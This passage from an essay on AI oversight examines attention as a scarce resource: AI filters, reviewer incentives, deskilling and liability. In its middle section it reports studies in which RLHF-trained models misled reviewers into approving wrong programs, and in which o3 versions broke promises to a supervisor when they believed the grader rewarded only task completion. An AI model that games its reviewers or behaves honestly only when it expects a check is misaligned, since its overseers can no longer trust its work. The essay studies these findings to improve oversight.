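The correlations come from other tasks, so the middle rows are only illustrations. But they show how quickly the benefit of a second filter shrinks, even when it comes from a different company. A third and fourth similar model would add even less, because the remaining flaws are the ones such models tend to miss. A person is a better second filter by this measure, but using one takes up human attention, which the filters were supposed to save.

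### When a filter can be relied on

Overseers can rely on a filter only if they can find out what it misses. Randomly sampling the rejected items is the least biased method, but in the running example it takes about 470 readings to find each missed flaw. Planting known flaws takes less work. If reviewers plant 50 and the filter flags 40, they can estimate that it catches roughly 80% of flaws, but only of the kinds that somebody knew how to plant. The estimate also no longer holds once the model that produces the work changes or learns what the filter looks for.

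The filter's mistakes must also differ from those of the model it screens and of any other filter behind it. A proof checker meets this condition almost perfectly, but another language model may not, and a model reviewing its own work is the least likely to. If nobody can show that the mistakes differ, overseers should treat agreement among several models as little more evidence than one model's judgment.

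For AI filtering to work, the person relying on it needs to be able to open the evidence behind a summary, preferably before seeing the model's verdict, and needs to be competent to judge that evidence. For the Riemann hypothesis, the filter reduced 17 million lines to a statement that mathematicians could judge. But a filter may reduce a safety proposal from a hundred pages to one and leave the reader no better able to say whether the proposal would work.

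## Where does treating attention as a scarce resource mislead?

Anyone who has reviewers read some outputs and skip others is allocating attention. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) makes a strong general case for treating this as an economic problem. It quotes Simon's talk and argues that economists should put attention beside land, labour and capital, because it is in short supply and has competing uses. A reviewer can't spend the same hour on two agents' code, for example. The paper also describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which people worked on two tasks at once but earned money only if they did the main one perfectly. People put the main task first and gave the other whatever capacity they had left, much as an economist would advise.

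Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims set out in 2003, is the formal version. In a common form of it, a person chooses what to find out so as to maximise

expected payoff − λ × I

where I is the number of bits by which they reduce their uncertainty and λ is what each bit costs them. An output that is as likely to be flawed as sound carries one bit of uncertainty, while an output with a 1% chance of a flaw carries only 0.08. Unless the stakes differ, the doubtful output deserves far more attention. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, arrive at a similar policy: let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones.

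Objections to the economics of attention often apply more to people who took up the idea later than to Simon himself. He was writing about how to design organisations, and he needed little more than the fact that people can attend to only a few things at once. His managers satisfice, so they don't solve Sims's maximisation problem, and his remedy works whether or not attention has a price.

### Output that adapts to its reviewer

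Simon compared information using up attention to rabbits eating lettuce. The comparison misleads when developers train a model on reviewers' approval, because reviewers then influence what they will have to review. Each verdict pushes the model's later output towards whatever reviewers let through.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this on models that were small for the time. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce what people rate highly. In the programming half of the study, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. They usually wrote two or three simple ones. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Once the model had been trained this way, the students approved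 its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They therefore caught about 52% of wrong programs instead of 70%, and would have had to examine about a third more programs to catch as many wrong ones.

The other half of the study, on questions about a long story, found even larger effects but is less reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories very short. The model could not have answered 86–88% of the questions from what was left, and the program that scored its answers received none of the story. They repaired only one setting, supplying the full story and using a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from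 49% to 72%, and the signs of gaming disappeared. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique that includes a reply, the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the story from the scorer because real reviewers don't have time to check long texts either. If so, the repair is also informative, because a checker who can't see the evidence can reward only what sounds right, while letting the checker see it makes being right a good way to score.

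In the more recent *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested a much stronger model. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

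| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. The o3 that people used had gone through safety training, so these figures don't describe it. But a model like the late version would behave best where it expected someone to check for honesty. Reviewers would find few flaws there, so a manager who assigned them to the areas where they had found the most flaws would send them elsewhere.

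An economist could reply that tax inspectors face the same problem and deal with it by making some audits random. Simon's father also knew that some information comes from people who want something, as his rule about salesmen shows. Random audits do protect coverage, because nobody can predict which outputs a reviewer will open, but they don't protect the rate at which reviewers detect problems in the outputs they open. The students in Wen and colleagues' study were looking at incorrect programs when they approved them.

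### The price of a careful look

An employer can buy an hour of a reviewer's time, but usually can't see how carefully the reviewer is looking. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, it costs more to motivate people to check AI as it becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Take a simplified version, in which a reviewer earns money only for errors found, and a careful check finds any error that is there. Checking is worth the reviewer's trouble when

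bonus × error rate ≥ cost of effort

If checking an output costs the reviewer $1 in effort, a bonus of $10 for each error caught is enough when 10% of outputs contain errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bonus has to be $1,000, but the employer pays it only once per thousand outputs, or $1 per output on average. Paying for correct results instead is far more expensive. A reviewer who approves everything unread still collects the fee on 99.9% of outputs. Checking earns them the fee only on the other 0.1%, so the fee has to be $1,000, and the employer owes it on every output.

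| AI's error rate | Bonus per error found | Average cost per output | Fee per correct output | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1 | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the employer can't fine anyone, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. For more elaborate schemes based on accuracy, the minimum they prove grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of that number, but still without limit.

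Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and reviewers can't tell which, a $20 bonus for each planted error found makes checking worth $1 per output, however reliable the AI is. But if the AI itself makes errors in 0.1% of outputs, reviewers would find about fifty planted errors for every real one. A reviewer who learned to recognize the planted errors could earn nearly all of the money by searching only for those.

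These models assume that reviewers work only for money, which is too cynical. The developers who described reading every line of high-stakes code didn't mention bonuses. Still, Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so the problem also occurs in practice. The paradox and its solution both come from economics, so they count against treating attention as a supply that can be used whether or not reviewers have a reason to give it, not against using economics here.

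### Where reviewers come from

People mostly learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over much of the work they learned on. Catalini and colleagues call the result the Missing Junior Loop. Companies automate entry-level tasks because it is cheaper, and some years later they find that nobody has learned enough to check the AI. Their equation is

growth of expertise = δ × E^γ × (P + σX)^(1−γ) − d × expertise

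Here E is time spent in education, P is practice on real work, X is practice in simulations, and σ is how lifelike the simulations are. The constant δ sets the speed of learning, γ sets the weight of theory relative to practice, and d sets how fast expertise fades. If theory and practice count equally (γ = ½) and nobody uses simulations, cutting practice to a quarter of its old level halves the rate at which people build new expertise, and in the long run halves the stock of expertise too. Without any practice, people build no new expertise, however much education they get.

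Catalini and colleagues see realistic simulation as the main solution. They also describe a Codifier's Curse, in which experts who correct an AI's work supply the data for automating their own work.

Management by exception, Simon's remedy for scarce attention, can keep newcomers from learning what normal looks like, because it spares them the routine cases they would learn from.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) asks how much work people must keep doing themselves to avoid losing a skill they already have. In its basic model, they learn from cases that the AI would have got wrong and forget while the AI does the work. Skill holds steady when the share of cases they work themselves is

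h = f / (gπ + f)

where π is the AI's failure rate, g is how fast people learn and f is how fast they forget. If g and f are equal, people must work 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails on 10%, and 99% when it fails on 1%. This seems too pessimistic, because a radiologist who reads a scan unaided presumably learns something from ordinary scans too. The paper allows for that. If a case the AI gets right teaches half as much as one it gets wrong, the 99% drops to about 66%. The required share still rises as the AI improves, unless both kinds of case teach equally well.

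There is little direct evidence that people lose skill this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced AI to help find polyps. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

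The patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which could matter a lot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

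A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI but showed no clear gain or loss once it was gone.

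Neither study tests the Missing Junior Loop, which concerns people who never learn the job, over years rather than months, so it remains a plausible prediction. Economists can accommodate it by treating expertise as capital that needs investment. It follows that an organisation should make people work through some cases that a filter could have spared them, which is slightly odd advice from Simon's point of view. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this practice to making pilots fly regularly without the autopilot.

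### Who decides how much attention there is

Biology limits how much one reviewer can take in, but a company chooses how many reviewers to employ. Suppose another reviewer would cost $200,000 a year and prevent an average of $500,000 in harm, of which $100,000 would fall on the company and the rest on customers and strangers. Not hiring the reviewer leaves the company $100,000 better off, but everyone together $300,000 worse off. The existing staff would be right to say they have too much to read, but the shortage would result from the company's budget. Better filtering might even prolong the shortage by making it easier to tolerate.

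Catalini and colleagues expect this to be common, because companies that release unchecked AI work keep the gains and share the risk with everybody else. They want liability rules that make companies pay for the harm. This standard economic answer fits the framework well, but it leaves open who should pay. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model how to split liability between a manufacturer, who decides how accurate to make an AI, and a user whose reliance on its predictions may injure someone else. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover.

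Those harms are a problem even for an overseer who cares about everyone. You's model of screening, for instance, treats every item worth verifying as equally valuable. Suppose an hour spent on routine code finds two flaws that would have cost $500 each, while an hour spent checking whether an agent could shut down a power station has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a flaw that would have cost $50 million. The routine hour saves $1,000 and the other saves $500 on average, so the overseer spends the hour on routine code.

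The usual reply is to give large losses more weight, since people may not recover from them. If a $50 million loss counts three times as heavily, the power station comes out ahead, $1,500 to $1,000. But nobody knows that the chance is 1 in 100,000. If it were 1 in 10,000, the power station would come out ahead without any extra weight. Experience won't establish the chance either, because a reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would expect to find such a flaw once in fifty years, and a manager who went by results would have moved them to other work long before. It seems safer to reserve some hours for such checks in advance and not to judge the checks by what they find.

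### Whether attention is one resource

Some psychologists deny that attention is a single resource. In 1984 David Navon compared mental resources to the stone in stone soup, which gets the credit for what the other ingredients do. Bernhard Hommel and colleagues argued in 2019 that the word "attention" covers too many different processes to explain anything. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz partly agree, and describe attention as a series of limits at different stages of processing. They cite a 1957 experiment in which people who heard a different passage in each ear at the same time could follow only one, but had little trouble with a single passage played at double speed.

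If supervising agents is similar to listening, a person might do better to read ten agents' logs quickly, one after another, than to watch all ten at once for the same total time. A reviewer who loses track of how a large program fits together may be short of working memory, which shorter summaries might not help. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz still think economists can usually treat attention as one resource. That seems reasonable for deciding how many reviewers to hire, but much less reasonable for deciding what information to show them.
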